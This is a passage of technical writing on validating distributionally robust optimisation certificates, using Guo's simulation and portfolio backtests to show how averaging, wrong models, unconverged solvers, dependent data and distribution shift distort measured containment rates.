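**Averages over easy and hard cases.** The 95.5% containment of Guo's conformal radius is an average over 25 combinations of demand distribution and sample size. The rate in single combinations ranged from 84.4% to 98.3%, and several small samples with contaminated demand were clearly below 95%. With 1,000 problems per combination the standard error is 0.7 points, so chance does not explain a rate of 84.4%. A spread between settings much larger than the simulation error is a sign that the average combines easy and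 hard cases.

A wrong model makes the spread worse. In another experiment, Guo's predictive model is a neural network that forecasts a distribution from current conditions. The table gives measured containment, again according to the approximate distance, against a 95% target.

| Centre and radius | Familiar conditions | Unseen low values | Unseen high values | Wrong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
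| Sample, conformal | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 88.8% |
| Network, conformal | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| Network, with a safety margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% | 81.4% |

The network appears to work under familiar conditions. When the model is wrong, its ball does not contain the source in four problems out of five, and containment is only 33.2% even with the safety margin. The network's average regret was also higher than the plain sample's.

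**An unconverged solver.** If the solver has not finished minimising over decisions and multipliers, the reported value is too high but still valid. Plotting the certificate against the radius often reveals this, because the exact curve starts at the empirical minimum, never falls, is concave and rises by at most $L$ per unit of radius. If the solver underestimates the inner maximum, the reported value can be too low, and the curve can still have the right shape. In the earlier example with an order of 80, a local search returned 49.8 when the worst case was 54.1. Computing the expected loss of a bad distribution inside the ball can catch this error, since no valid bound on the worst case can be below that loss. The distribution constructed by hand for that example gives 54.1.

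Runs in which the solver fails must also be counted, since they are often the difficult ones. Guo keeps failed runs in the denominators. In *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, seven of the 1,000 samples of size 10 do not satisfy the conditions for one comparison, but the containment rates still use all 1,000. An unexplained change in the number of runs between columns of a table is a sign of trouble.

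**Dependent data.** Simulations usually draw independent observations, but real sales on successive days are related. Suppose the correlation between the newsvendor's daily losses is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day. The variance of a 100-day average is then about three times as large as with independent days. An upper bound from 100 held-out days with the usual margin of 3.8 holds about 83% of the time, while a simulation with independent days would give 95%. Misses that come in clusters are a sign of this problem.

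Guo tested this with a sequence of 1,500 observations in which the distribution changes abruptly. A conformal radius that treats the observations as exchangeable contained the source at only 59.3% of time points, by the approximate measure, and never recovered after the change. A radius that adapts to recent misses contained it at 94.9% and recovered after 123 observations. A method that gives recent data more weight contained it at 94.7% and recovered after 292.

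On real returns the tester does not know the source and can only compare the certificate with later data. Guo did this for 216 monthly portfolio decisions between 2007 and 2025. With the bootstrap radius, the certificate passed in 80.6% of months for a set of 49 industry portfolios and in 91.7% for ten exchange-traded funds. It had never failed in the simulated portfolios. Noise in a single month's returns may explain part of the difference, since it lowers the measured rate even when a certificate is valid. The corrected conformal radius could not be compared because it was infinite. Only 12 calibration periods were available, and the 95% level requires at least 19.
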